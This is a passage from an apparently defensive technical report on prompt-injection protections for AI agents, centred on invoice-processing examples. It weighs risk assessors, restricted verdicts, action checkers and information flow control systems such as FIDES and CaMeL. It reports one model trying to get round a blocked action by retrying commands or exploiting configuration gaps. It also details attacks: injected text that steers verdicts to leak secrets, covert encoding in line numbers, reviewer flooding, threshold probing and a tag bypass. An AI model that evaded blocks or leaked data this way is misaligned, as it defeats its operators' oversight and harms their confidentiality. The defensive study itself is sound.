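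If the assessor and the agent fail independently, the share of attacks that succeed is the product of their error rates. For example, if the assessor misses 5% of attacks and the agent obeys 1% of those it reads, 0.05% should succeed. But an attacker can search for text that defeats both, as the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* did, and the share can then be higher.

### False answers in the right format

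A restricted answer is supposed to make the reader safe even if the assessor fails. Jacob and colleagues argue that a command needs some free text, and the permitted answers allow no words that the designer hasn't checked in advance. They add that an attack on the quarantined model doesn't harm the agent overall, because that model doesn't choose the agent's actions.

The argument is sound for takeover if the answers are small enough. An attacker who can only choose among forty verdicts cannot make an invoice agent email its supplier list to a stranger unless the company has attached that action to one of them. But the claim about harm is too strong. The agent bases its decision partly on the quarantined model's answer, so an attacker who controls the answer has some control over the decision.

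Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception. An attacker could get the quarantined model to return irrelevant information that misleads the privileged agent. They consider this arguably distinct from prompt injection, but the distinction is hard to maintain for an assessor. They define a prompt injection as any input that makes a model deviate from its task, and an assessor that returns level 1 because it followed an instruction in the invoice has clearly done that. With the restricted format, the attacker can trigger only one of a few actions that the company has chosen, rather than any action the agent could take.

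Their zero success rates also don't show whether an attacker can steer the verdict, because the attacks in those tests were commands or requests to the agent, not attempts to obtain a particular permitted answer. A fairer test would reward the attacker for getting a hostile invoice rated level 1 or an honest one rated level 5.

**False reassurance** is the more obvious danger. If a hostile invoice gets level 1, the agent opens it with all its tools, just as it would have without an assessor. The company is worse off only if it has come to rely on the verdict, for instance by giving the agent a payment tool it would otherwise have withheld or by telling clerks to skip their usual checks. A sensible rule is that a verdict can remove permissions but never add them. Treating the invoice as trusted because of its verdict would be *endorsement*, which needs stronger grounds.

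**False alarms** can also serve an attacker by keeping honest content from its reader. The attacker in the shopping test wanted this, and used a fake safety alert to try to stop the agent from buying the right product. Someone could also post a crude injection under a rival's product so that an assessor flags the whole page. In accounts payable, a criminal might insert suspicious text into a shared email thread, which the genuine supplier's next reply would then quote. If the agent discards that reply at level 5, the supplier goes unpaid without anyone knowing why.

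An attacker could also flood the security team with obviously suspicious invoices and send the real attack while the team is busy. Adding reviewers would be expensive, and sending more messages costs the attacker almost nothing. Holding flagged invoices for a few weeks would be safer than deleting them. Assessing each part of an email thread separately would prevent one person's text from getting another person's text flagged.

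**Large payments** can depend on a single yes-or-no verdict. Suppose an agent pays any invoice that the assessor calls genuine, and one fraudulent invoice in 100 gets through, for $50,000. Each attempt then earns the criminal $500 on average. Halving the error rate would still leave $250, which is more than another email costs to send. Limiting unreviewed payments to $500 would cut the average to $5, even if the assessor didn't improve.

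Clinton recommends that a person review any destructive or irreversible decision by an agent that uses untrusted sources. For example, an email agent that relies on web searches might be allowed to write drafts but not send them. For invoices, the company could reserve review for large payments and new bank accounts, so that clerks don't get into the habit of approving everything. Ordinary code can identify these cases, and it should do so whatever the verdict.

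### Several assessors, several readings

A second assessor can reduce missed attacks or false alarms, depending on how the two verdicts are combined. Suppose two assessors each catch 95% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless inputs, and their errors are independent. If the company acts when either raises an alarm, it misses only 0.25% of attacks but flags about 2% of harmless inputs. If it acts only when both do, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01%, and the million-email example would give about 900 true alarms and 100 false ones. But requiring both alarms also helps the attacker, who then needs to fool only one assessor.

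Two assessors may well miss the same attacks. Suppose each misses 5% of attacks, and 80% of the attacks that get past the first also get past the second. Even if an alarm from either is enough to flag an input, the pair misses 4% of attacks, compared with 0.25% if their misses were independent. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that its attacks still worked when it combined several detectors. Detectors trained on similar collections of attacks probably miss similar attacks, so assessors that use different kinds of evidence are better. For example, a text detector, a detonation sandbox and a comparison of bank details are unlikely to all fail for the same reason.

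Taking the median, as the shopping agent did with review scores, protects against a few false answers when there are many inputs. Suppose five reviews score 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 for how strongly they support the product. If an attacker turns one of the 9s into a 0, the average falls from 8.2 to 6.4 but the median stays at 8. But an attacker who posts six new reviews that each score 0 brings the median down to 0. Scathing reviews would be enough to do this, without any prompt injection, so the median's reliability depends on how well the site controls who can post.

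An invoice usually has to be judged alone. The assessor could read it five times and take the median risk level, but every reading would include the same hostile text. An injection that fools the assessor in 30% of readings fools it in at least three of the five about 16% of the time. For an injection that works in 80% of readings, this happens about 94% of the time, so taking the median makes a strong attack more likely to succeed. Taking the highest of the five levels would be safer because the injection would have to work in all five readings, which happens about 33% of the time for the stronger injection and 0.2% for the weaker one, but it would also cause more false alarms.

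Calibration can help the company decide which invoices a clerk should check. Suppose a check costs $5 and always finds fraud, and an undetected fraud costs $10,000. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above one in 2,000. If one in 1,000 invoices is hostile and there is no detector, the clerk should check them all. With the detector in the earlier example, an invoice that raises no alarm has a one-in-20,000 chance of being hostile, so the clerk can skip it.

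That saving disappears when attackers adapt. If the detector then catches only 10% of attacks, an invoice with no alarm has a one-in-1,100 chance of being hostile, and the clerk should go back to checking every invoice. The detector's scores will still look normal, so to discover the problem the company needs a clerk to check a random sample of the invoices that raised no alarm.

### Checking the action instead of the input

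A checker can avoid reading the attacker's text by examining what the agent proposes to do. The controller gives the checker the user's request, the company's rules and the proposed tool call, but not the PDF invoice, so an injection in the invoice can't reach the checker directly.

Two coding products already check actions. Auto mode, the default permission setting in Anthropic's Claude Code, combines the injection probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex has a second model judge certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. A checker that judges actions is still exposed to injections if it also receives the agent's full history.

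Anthropic tested auto mode on 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode, compared with 2.64% of attempts without safeguards. One attack succeeded against the earlier Fable 5. An attacker has to get past both the probes on the input and the classifier on the output, which should be harder than getting past two filters on the same text. But red teamers had developed these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how well auto mode would stop an attacker who had studied it.

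Hostile text can still reach a shielded checker through the tool call. If the agent asks to send an email, the body may contain lines copied from the invoice. The controller can replace the body with an opaque variable, but then the checker has to judge the action by its recipient and type alone, and the forwarding requested in the October email would look routine.

A fraudulent payment can look routine too. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay this month's invoices, and the agent proposes to send $48,000 to the account printed on one of them. The payment fits the request, so a checker with no other information would probably approve it. A checker with the company's supplier records could see that the account number doesn't match. The agent shouldn't be able to dismiss the mismatch by saying that the supplier has confirmed a new account, because it may have learned that from the attacker.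 The checker should take such facts only from sources that the invoice can't affect.

Shielding can also cause false alarms. If a user tells the agent to follow the payment schedule in an attached letter, the checker can't see the letter and may block payments that the user wanted. The agent could ask the user to approve the amounts, but this would interrupt the user again.

A check is useful only if the agent can't get round it. OpenAI tested what its models do after Auto-review blocks an action, including when the feature was badly configured. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of cases, it exploited gaps in the configuration. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts. A hijacked agent may be more persistent, so the controller should enforce the block itself and treat a slightly altered version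 of a blocked payment as the same request.

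## What the verdict can leak

A verdict keeps an invoice's text away from the agent, but it still reveals something about the invoice, and the agent's next action may reveal some of that to others. Three parties could learn something they shouldn't.

The reader could learn about private content from the verdict. If the company's agent also sorts the finance director's mail, and an email from a hospital is labeled "distressing content", the agent learns something personal without opening the email and might repeat it in a log or a status report. The attacker could learn about the company's data or the assessor's rules by noticing which invoices get a reply or a payment. If an outside service does the assessing, its operator learns what the company submitted, and sometimes anyone who searches the operator's website can learn it too.

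### Counting the bits

The *capacity* of a verdict is the most information it can carry, in bits. A verdict with *k* possible values has a capacity of at most log₂(*k*) bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice of four carries at most two. The invoice assessor's five risk levels and eight categories allow 40 combinations, or about 5.3 bits. A hundred verdicts can carry up to 532 bits, enough for four 128-bit encryption keys.

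*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) relates such numbers to the chance that an adversary guesses a secret in one try. *Min-entropy leakage* is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which seeing a program's output raises that chance. If the program uses no randomness and all values of the secret are equally likely, the leakage is exactly log₂ of the number of possible outputs. A verdict with 40 possible values can therefore multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most 40. For a six-digit code, that raises the chance from one in a million to at most one in 25,000.

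Researchers had usually measured leakage with mutual information, which is an average, and Smith showed how an average can mislead. By this measure, a program that prints a 64-bit secret in full if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise prints 1, leaks about 8.2 bits. A program that always prints the secret's last nine bits leaks 9, so it looks slightly worse. But the first program reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while the second always leaves 55 bits to guess. Min-entropy leakage ranks them more sensibly, at about 61 bits for the first and 9 for the second. An assessor that quoted a password once in every thousand emails would also look safe on average.

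*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) gives a formula that also covers verdicts with some randomness. For each possible verdict, it takes the highest probability with which any input produces that verdict. The capacity in bits is log₂ of the sum of these probabilities. If a yes-or-no assessor deliberately gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and the capacity is 0.85 bits. An assessor that chose its verdicts by coin toss would have a capacity of zero, but its verdicts would be useless.

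A program's capacity is the most it can leak, and it may leak far less. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of checking a random 64-bit password. The check has a capacity of one bit, but on average it leaks only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits, because the answer is almost always "wrong". It would leak the full bit only if "right" and "wrong" were equally likely. An attacker who can choose the question may be able to make the two answers equally likely, so a company should plan for a leak of the full capacity.

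### A restricted form can still carry a lot

The restricted answers described earlier contain no free text, but their capacities vary enormously.

| Answer | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Invoice verdict | 40 | 5.3 bits |
| One hourly meeting slot in a week of nine-hour days | 63 | 6.0 bits |
| Invoice total up to $50,000, in cents | about 5 million | 22.3 bits |
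| One suspicious code region | 24 billion | 34.5 bits |
| Any selection of the 63 meeting slots | 2⁶³ | 63 bits |
| Ten suspicious code regions, in order | (24 billion)¹⁰ | 345 bits |

The code regions come from the bug-fixing agent that Jacob and colleagues built. Each region is described by a file number, one of eight roles and two line numbers. In a project with 3,000 files of up to 1,000 lines, that allows 24 billion combinations (3,000 × 8 × 1,000 × 1,000). There are only about 8 billion strings of seven lowercase letters, so a single region could encode any seven-letter word, and ten regions could encode a 70-letter message.

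A hijacked quarantined model could leak a password it had found in the code by encoding it in the line numbers it reports. The privileged agent would see a list of strange line numbers and would be very unlikely to read them as an instruction, so it would still be protected against takeover. But anyone who knew the encoding and could see the list, perhaps in a public log of the agent's work, could recover the password.

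Restricting an answer's form keeps instructions away from the reader, while restricting its capacity limits how much of a secret can get out. A six-letter text field can carry only 28 bits, less than one code region, but it can still hold the word "delete", which an agent might obey. The invoice verdict does well on both counts, but the details the agent requests afterward can also leak information, and the invoice total alone carries four times as much as the verdict.

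### When the assessor knows a secret

An assessor that has seen only the attacker's invoice can reveal little to the attacker except its own rules. If the company also gives it confidential data, for example to compare the invoice with past payments, it can reveal that data too. Dongol examined four cases that show how such data can escape, with proofs checked by computer. In these cases, a leak is anything the attacker learns only because the model obeyed an injection.

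In the earlier **Untagged Dual LLM** example, a hijacked quarantined model quotes its user's private notes in a reply to the attacker's email. An assessor restricted to 40 verdicts couldn't quote the notes, but it could still choose its verdict based on them.

In **Tagged Dual LLM**, the software tags the notes as private and the email as public, and it tags an answer as private if any of the information behind it was private. A monitor blocks private values from being sent to anyone outside. Dongol proved that this stops the leak however the quarantined model behaves. But it also stops every honest reply, because the model had access to the notes when writing it. The protection also fails if the attacker can see blocked requests in full, for instance in an error message that quotes the reply. Showing only which tool the monitor blocked is harmless in this case.

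**Tagged Branch** most closely resembles a verdict. The tags and the monitor are the same, but the agent uses the quarantined model's answer to decide whether to send the attacker a 1 or a 0. Both numbers are public constants, so the monitor allows either. An injection can make the answer 1 exactly when the private note is 1, so the message reveals the note.

In the invoice example, suppose the assessor can see the company's bank balance. An attacker sends an invoice with hidden text instructing the assessor to return level 1 if the balance is above $1 million and level 5 otherwise. At level 1, the agent opens the invoice and emails the sender to confirm receipt. At level 5, it discards the invoice. The confirmation contains nothing confidential, but if it arrives, the attacker learns that the balance is above $1 million. Dongol modelled the tags on CaMeL, a system that tracks private data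 through an agent's plan. CaMeL has a strict mode, designed to prevent this kind of leak, that also tags a value with the conditions that led to it. Dongol leaves the analysis of that mode to future work.

**Permission Probe** needs no message. A private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal logging tool, and an injected email makes the model try to use it. The monitor allows the call only if the setting is on. An attacker who can't see whether the call was allowed learns nothing, whatever the injection contains. If a refusal appears in an error message or a public log, the attacker learns that the setting is off.

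In Permission Probe, the name of the refused tool is enough to leak the secret, because the refusal depends on the secret. Naming the tool was harmless in Tagged Dual LLM, which refuses the message every time. A company can safely show a refusal only if it would have refused no matter what the secret was. An automatic reply saying that an invoice exceeds the supplier's approved limit is unsafe, because whether it is sent depends on that limit.

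An assessor's choice of what to read can also leak a secret. In another of Dongol's cases, an injected program loads one of two web pages depending on a secret, and the attacker, who runs the server, sees which page it loads. An assessor that follows links in invoices could reveal a secret this way before it returns a verdict.

Proofs of this kind don't limit the number of bits that can leak. Dongol gives the example of an agent that tells anyone whether their guess at a secret is right. An injection that reveals the whole secret still passes the main test, because for any two possible secrets, someone could already have told them apart with the right guess. Dongol defines a stricter test that rejects this example, and a company could also limit capacity.

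### Repeated questions

The attacker usually sees much less than the full verdict. The invoice agent can take four actions, which could reveal at most two bits even if the attacker could tell them all apart. An attacker who sees only whether a confirmation arrives learns at most one bit per invoice, but can send another invoice with a different question. A nine-digit account number contains slightly under 30 bits, so 30 invoices could be enough to extract it from a hijacked assessor that knows it.

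How fast a secret leaks depends on the kind of question. Smith compares a password check with a binary search, which reveals whether the secret is above or below each guess. Both have a capacity of one bit per question, but *n* wrong passwords rule out only *n* possibilities, while *n* well-chosen comparisons can distinguish among 2ⁿ. After 1,000 questions, the password check has revealed at most about 10 bits, and the binary search could have revealed 1,000 if the secret was that long.

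Mestel proved that the total leak from a deterministic system with a finite number of states always grows either logarithmically, as with passwords, or linearly, as with binary search. An efficient algorithm can determine which. Mestel regards logarithmic growth as safe and linear growth as dangerous. The result doesn't yet extend to systems with randomness, so it doesn't cover most uses of language models. A company could in principle still apply it to the controller's own rules.

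Those rules can leak without any injection. Suppose the controller sends every invoice above a secret amount to a clerk, which delays payment by a day. An attacker who can get small test invoices paid, perhaps as a genuine but dishonest supplier, can vary the amount and note which payments are delayed. If the threshold is a whole number of dollars below $50,000, binary search finds it in 16 invoices. The attacker can then keep every fraudulent invoice just below it.

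Adding random errors to the verdict gives less protection than the capacity formula implies. If the assessor reverses its verdict at random 10% of the time and the attacker can repeat the same question five times, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) found a similar effect when firms disguised their figures before asking an outside language model about them. Sixty test firms each asked 16 questions that involved the same price and cost. When the software drew a new disguise for every question, an attacker recovered more of the hidden figures as the questions accumulated, but when it reused one disguise, the attacker recovered close to what a single question revealed.

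An assessor that uses randomness should therefore store its verdict with the input's hash and return that verdict if it receives the same input again. This won't stop an attacker who changes each copy slightly.

### Timing and test drafts

The timing of an answer can leak private information even when its content reveals nothing new. In Dongol's Call Approval case, the user approves the exact text of each reply, and an injection tries to send a private value. The monitor lets the injected message through only if the private value matches the approved text. Either way, the attacker receives one message with the approved text. But the message arrives one step earlier if the two match, so an attacker who can time the steps learns whether they do.

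An assessor has the same weakness if it gives doubtful invoices a second, slower examination. A 50-millisecond difference would be hard to detect by email because delivery times vary far more. A delay of fifteen minutes in a sandbox or several hours in a clerk's queue would be easier to notice.

Attackers can also use the verdict to improve their drafts. They send an invoice, see whether it gets the normal confirmation, reword it and try again. A numerical score would help them more, as it helped the automated search described earlier. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) finds that the number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the information each query reveals, which favors coarse verdicts.

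An explanation helps the attacker even more. If the agent tells a sender that it rejected an invoice because it contained text invisible to a human reader, an honest supplier can fix a badly made PDF, but an attacker learns which trick to drop. The reason codes suggested earlier are safe to share with the security team but shouldn't go to the sender.

### What an outside service learns

If a company has to upload an invoice to get a verdict on it, keeping the verdict narrow does not protect the invoice. Redacting the invoice before uploading it helps only if the company's later messages don't reveal the private details it removed.

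Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, studied systems in which a small model on the user's device reads a private document and works with a larger cloud model that sees the question but not the document. To save time, the small model drafts the next few words and the cloud model accepts or rejects them. In the paper's example, a user asks whether they can transfer $5,000. The small model, which has read the bank statement, drafts a reply giving the balance as $12,480. The cloud model rejects the draft and answers that this depends on the balance. The user sees a harmless answer, but the draft has already reached the cloud provider.

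They tested this by hiding a six-digit code in documents. The code never appeared in an answer, yet all six digits reached the cloud in rejected drafts in 5 of 48 sessions. Counting partial leaks would raise that number. Anyone who checked only the answers would have missed these leaks, and a company that checked only its assessor's verdicts would miss similar ones.

Their solution sends the cloud only the original question and parts of the answer that the user will see. A ledger on the device limits how much the answer can reveal, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). Budgets for separate answers about the same document add up. A budget of 4 nats, or 5.8 bits, caps the cloud's chance of guessing a six-digit code at 34%. This is a far weaker limit than the one in 25,000 for a verdict with 40 possible values, which has a similar capacity. The ledger guarantees only an average limit, so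 unlike a short list of fixed verdicts, it can't rule out an answer that occasionally reveals the whole code.

The budget also lowers accuracy. On school maths problems with the numbers hidden from the cloud model, the smaller of two local models got 41% right alone and 83% with the cloud model's help and no budget. Without a budget, answers used an average of 52 to 72 nats, depending on the local model. With a budget of 16 nats or less, accuracy stayed close to what the cloud model achieved without the numbers. The leak can't be very small when an answer needs private details, but a danger verdict rarely needs them.

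Public scanners have caused much simpler leaks. Urlscan.io opens a submitted link in a browser and records the page, and anyone can search its public scans. In November 2022, the consultancy Positive Security reported finding password-reset links, shared documents and invoices there. Some came from companies' automated security tools, which had taken links from incoming emails and submitted them as public scans. An attacker could request a password reset for an employee of such a company, wait for the tool to submit the link, then find it in the public scans and use it to take over the account.

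A false alarm caused another leak in April 2025. Microsoft's Defender XDR security product wrongly flagged links to Adobe's document-sharing service as malicious. Some people checked the links by submitting them to ANY.RUN, an online sandbox whose free plan makes results public. According to ANY.RUN, this exposed more than a thousand files with confidential data from hundreds of companies. ANY.RUN made the results private, but some users kept sharing such documents publicly.

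In both cases, a precaution exposed documents that might well have stayed private if nobody had checked them. A public scanner can also help attackers. If they send a company a unique file and later find its hash on the scanner's website, they know someone has become suspicious.

### Passing verdicts between agents

Verdicts that reveal little separately can reveal a lot together. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example that involves no attacker. An assistant preparing an employee's expense report finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete clauses. It concludes that the employee may be looking for a new job and says so in the report to their manager.

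Across 1,000 tasks built around such combinations, six agents completed an average of 98.0% and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The tasks were synthetic, so these figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Telling the agents to protect privacy helped only slightly. *InferPriv* (2026) also found that agents' replies reveal much more through indirect clues than through direct statements, and that privacy instructions reduce the leakage but don't eliminate it.

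A company can instead limit what each agent receives. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) propose *minimum-necessary communication* in *MNC*. The developer lists the messages that one agent might send another, from a full explanation to a bare result. Software removes those that wouldn't let the recipient do its job, then sends the remaining message with the lowest estimated risk. It attaches conditions on who may receive the message and for what purpose, how long it stays valid, and whether anyone may forward, log or remember it. A monitor enforces these conditions. An agent that pays invoices might receive only "pay" or "hold", while the security team gets the category.

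Xu and colleagues tested this on 600 runs of tasks in which several agents had to cooperate. They measured how much better the most successful of five attackers could identify a private fact from the agents' internal messages than from the public result alone. With unrestricted sharing, the advantage was 32.6 percentage points. When agents shared only the minimum necessary, it fell to 3.5 points, and task completion rose from 37% to 57%. In a simpler control that allowed only short receipts, the advantage was also 3.5 points and completion was 53%, so most of the privacy gain came from keeping messages short.

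The attached conditions limited how messages were used after delivery. When the text was identical, a system that only rewrote messages allowed 99.9% of forbidden later uses, such as forwarding or long-term storage, while the full system allowed 0.4%. A finance director's "distressing content" verdict needs similar protection, because even a harmless-looking category stored in an agent's permanent memory could reveal more when later combined with other facts.

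### Remedies and their costs

**Withholding secrets from the assessor** is the most effective remedy, since an injection can't extract information the assessor doesn't have. Those secrets include other suppliers' invoices, because if the assessor read a batch together, a hidden instruction in one invoice could make the verdict depend on a competitor's prices.

The drawback is that the assessor can't notice that a supplier has doubled its prices or changed its bank account. Ordinary code can make those comparisons, as suggested earlier. Xu and colleagues tested a similar division of work on 400 tasks that needed private evidence. A system with unrestricted sharing completed 86.5% of the tasks and exposed forbidden information in 58.4%. Their basic system completed 68.4% and exposed it in 4.2%. Letting a trusted component handle the private part and return only a result raised completion to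 80.4% and reduced exposure to 1.6%.

**Coarser verdicts** reduce what the agent can pass on. The controller could send the risk level and category to the security team and tell the agent only which of the four actions to take. The agent would then receive two bits instead of 5.3. It could not explain its choice to a clerk who asked, so the clerk would have to contact the team.

**Limits on queries** cap the total information leaked. If an attacker can see one bit per invoice, a limit of ten invoices a month allows ten bits a month. An attacker can get round a limit on each sender by using many addresses, so the company needs a combined limit for all unfamiliar senders. That may delay genuine new suppliers, and an attacker could use up the allowance to block them.

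A limit on estimated risk is more flexible than a count of messages, but it has a cost too. Xu and colleagues varied the total risk that their system allowed in each run:

| Risk budget | Tasks completed | Attacker's advantage | Runs in which the system gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 points | 24.6% |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 2.1 points | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 points | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 points | 5.2% |
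| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 points | 4.7% |

Raising the budget from 1.0 to 2.0 increased the leak without increasing the number of completed tasks. Cutting it from 0.5 to 0.1 removed about two-thirds of the remaining leak, but the system then aborted a quarter of the runs.

**Silent refusals** hide the verdict from the sender. The controller can send the same acknowledgement for every email before the assessment, and the agent can then stay silent about invoices it rejects. An honest supplier would not be told that their invoice had gone to the security team, so a clerk would have to phone the supplier, using the number in the company's own records. Paying all approved invoices on a fixed day each week would hide most differences in timing, though the company might lose some discounts for early payment.

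A supplier can always tell whether the company eventually paid, so each invoice can reveal up to one bit. If neither the assessor nor the payment rules depend on confidential data, an attacker learns from that bit only whether the latest draft worked.

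## How information flow control compares

The tags that stopped the private notes from leaking in Dongol's example come from *information flow control*, a branch of computer security that goes back to the 1970s. It labels data and restricts where the labelled data can go and what it can affect, without having to judge whether a particular invoice is hostile.

### Labels and how they combine

A label usually has two parts. *Confidentiality* records who may see the data, and *integrity* records how far to trust it. In the simplest scheme, data is either secret or public, and either trusted or untrusted. A stranger's invoice is untrusted, and it is public because the company has no reason to hide it from the stranger who wrote it. The company's supplier records are secret and trusted.

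When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive value for each part of its label. A comparison of the invoice with the supplier records is therefore secret and untrusted, because it might reveal something about the records and the stranger may have influenced it. Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list people. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text made from both. For integrity, the labels list who could have written each document, and combining the documents merges the lists. If the same two groups could have written the documents, any of the four could have influenced the combined text.

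The results of ordinary code are easy to label precisely, because the sum of two numbers depends only on those numbers. A language model's answer may depend on anything in its context, so a cautious system gives the answer the combined label of the whole context. A single email from a stranger therefore makes everything the agent does afterwards untrusted, including actions it would have taken without the email. Some researchers try to reduce this problem by working out which messages influenced an answer and regenerating it from those messages alone.

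### Noninterference and its exceptions

*Noninterference* is the strictest rule for labelled data. For secrecy, it requires that an outsider sees the same thing in any two runs of a program that differ only in their secret inputs. For trust, it requires that every trusted output is the same in any two runs that differ only in their untrusted inputs.

Few useful systems can satisfy this requirement. A login page has to reveal whether a password was right, and the answer depends on the secret password. An agent that pays invoices has to let a stranger's text affect its payments. Real systems therefore allow exceptions. *Declassification* lets secret data, or something computed from it, be seen more widely, as when the login page reports a wrong password. *Endorsement* treats untrusted data as trusted, as when a clerk checks and approves an invoice.

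*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) points out that a system that allows either exception no longer has noninterference. Such a system needs rules about when an exception is safe.

### An estimate or a limit

A risk verdict estimates whether an invoice is hostile, while flow control limits what the invoice can influence in case it is. Attackers can adapt their wording until it fools the assessor, but no wording can change a label that depends only on where the text came from, so flow control's protection doesn't weaken as they adapt.

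The drawback is that flow control gives legitimate and hostile invoices from the same origin the same label. If one invoice in 1,000 is hostile, the other 999 face the same restrictions. Flow control also does little about harms that don't involve an agent's tools, such as a clerk believing a forged invoice or being distressed by a photograph.

### How FIDES works

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, adds labels to the ordinary agent loop:

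1. Software around each tool labels the data it returns according to its origin. The labels can differ by field, so an email's timestamp may be trusted while its subject and body are not.
2. FIDES compares each label with the label of the agent's context. If showing the data would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores it as an opaque variable. Otherwise, the agent sees it. The Dual LLM pattern, by contrast, hides outside content whatever the context's label.
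3. The agent can ask a quarantined model about a variable and specify a schema for the answer. The answer goes into a new variable, which inherits the label of everything used to produce it.
4. The agent can open a variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against the company's policy.

Information flow control relies mainly on two basic policies. The policy on consequential actions allows a tool call only if trusted data alone determined the choice of tool and its arguments. The confidentiality policy allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. A company can relax the policy on actions for particular arguments. For example, it can require that a message's recipient come from trusted data but allow the body to come from untrusted data, so the agent can forward a summary it has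 never read.

Some tasks still require the agent to learn something about hidden content. Suppose a user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and add the meeting to the calendar if there is one. The agent asks the quarantined model whether there is a request, allowing only true or false, and reads the answer. If the answer is true, the agent asks for the meeting details and passes them to the calendar tool in a variable, without reading them.

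The true-or-false (Boolean) answer is still untrusted, because whoever wrote the emails could have influenced it. FIDES therefore also labels the answer with its type. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, with Booleans lowest, then choices from a fixed list, then free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted Boolean in a consequential action while refusing untrusted free text. Costa and colleagues reason that one bit is unlikely to carry a prompt injection.

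However, the type doesn't record how many answers the agent has collected. Combining two Booleans in this ordering gives the type Boolean again, so an agent that has opened twenty of them can hold up to twenty untrusted bits under the same label. A company would need to limit the number of questions separately.

FIDES also gives secrets a weaker guarantee than full noninterference. This guarantee, called *explicit secrecy*, covers data that the agent sends directly but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. FIDES would therefore allow the Tagged Branch leak, where the agent sends one of two public numbers depending on a secret. Blocking such leaks would essentially mean disabling every tool with publicly visible effects once the agent had used a tool that might read a secret. Costa and colleagues considered that too restrictive.

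### What the labels cost on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo. The table shows the results with GPT-4o, averaged over five runs. The completion rates come from runs without attacks. The last column counts successful attacks in separate runs, excluding cases the researchers thought the benchmark had misjudged.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
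|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Both agents were secure with the policy, so hidden variables mainly helped FIDES complete more tasks. FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four environments, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent under the same kind of policy and 84% for the unprotected agent. Some of the loss from adding protection is intended, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls that lowered the trust level of its context. With o1, a stronger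 reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%, and its average lead over the ordinary agent grew to 16 percentage points. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

The zeros depend on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every route the attacks took. A company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. The researchers also did not count attacks that altered the text of an answer without changing the agent's actions or revealing private data. Nor did they count actions that their policies allowed, such as sending a Slack message without a link. In these tests, no attack broke the policy, but an attacker could still mislead someone who read the agent's summary.

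In their tests, the researchers didn't enforce fixed schemas on the quarantined model's answers because they found this unnecessary for most of the tasks. The tests therefore provide no evidence on how well a policy that accepts one untrusted bit would work.

In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The agent could see trusted amounts and dates, but the transaction's untrusted subject line was hidden. It decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because only trusted data had influenced the decision, but labels can't show whether that data was enough to make a good decision.

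### CaMeL's tags

In CaMeL, a privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before seeing any untrusted content. A special interpreter runs the program, tags every value with its origin and permitted recipients, and checks a policy before each tool call. The basic Dual LLM pattern has no such tags. They let the interpreter block the leak of private notes described earlier, but it also refuses honest replies written with access to the same notes.

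Tracking tags correctly is difficult. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows how an old programming trick can get a secret past CaMeL's tags. A program starts with two public variables, *rich* and *tmp*, both set to true. If the user's bank balance is above a threshold, the program sets *tmp* to false. If *tmp* is still true, it sets *rich* to false. Finally, it emails the attacker if *rich* is true.

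When the balance is high, the program skips the line that would change *rich*. CaMeL raises a variable's tag only on the branch that the program takes, so *rich* keeps its public tag and the program sends the email. When the balance is low, *rich* becomes false and the program sends nothing. The attacker learns whether the balance is above the threshold, even though the policy forbids sending anything that depends on the balance.

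The team also found that CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop outside the part of the system that tracks tags. Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so an attacker could extract the whole secret one bit at a time by causing many retries. Another flaw was that inserting an untrusted value into text could make it trusted.

In the team's tests with GPT-5.2, CaMeL's policy checks also reduced the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed from 67% to 37.5%.

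### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

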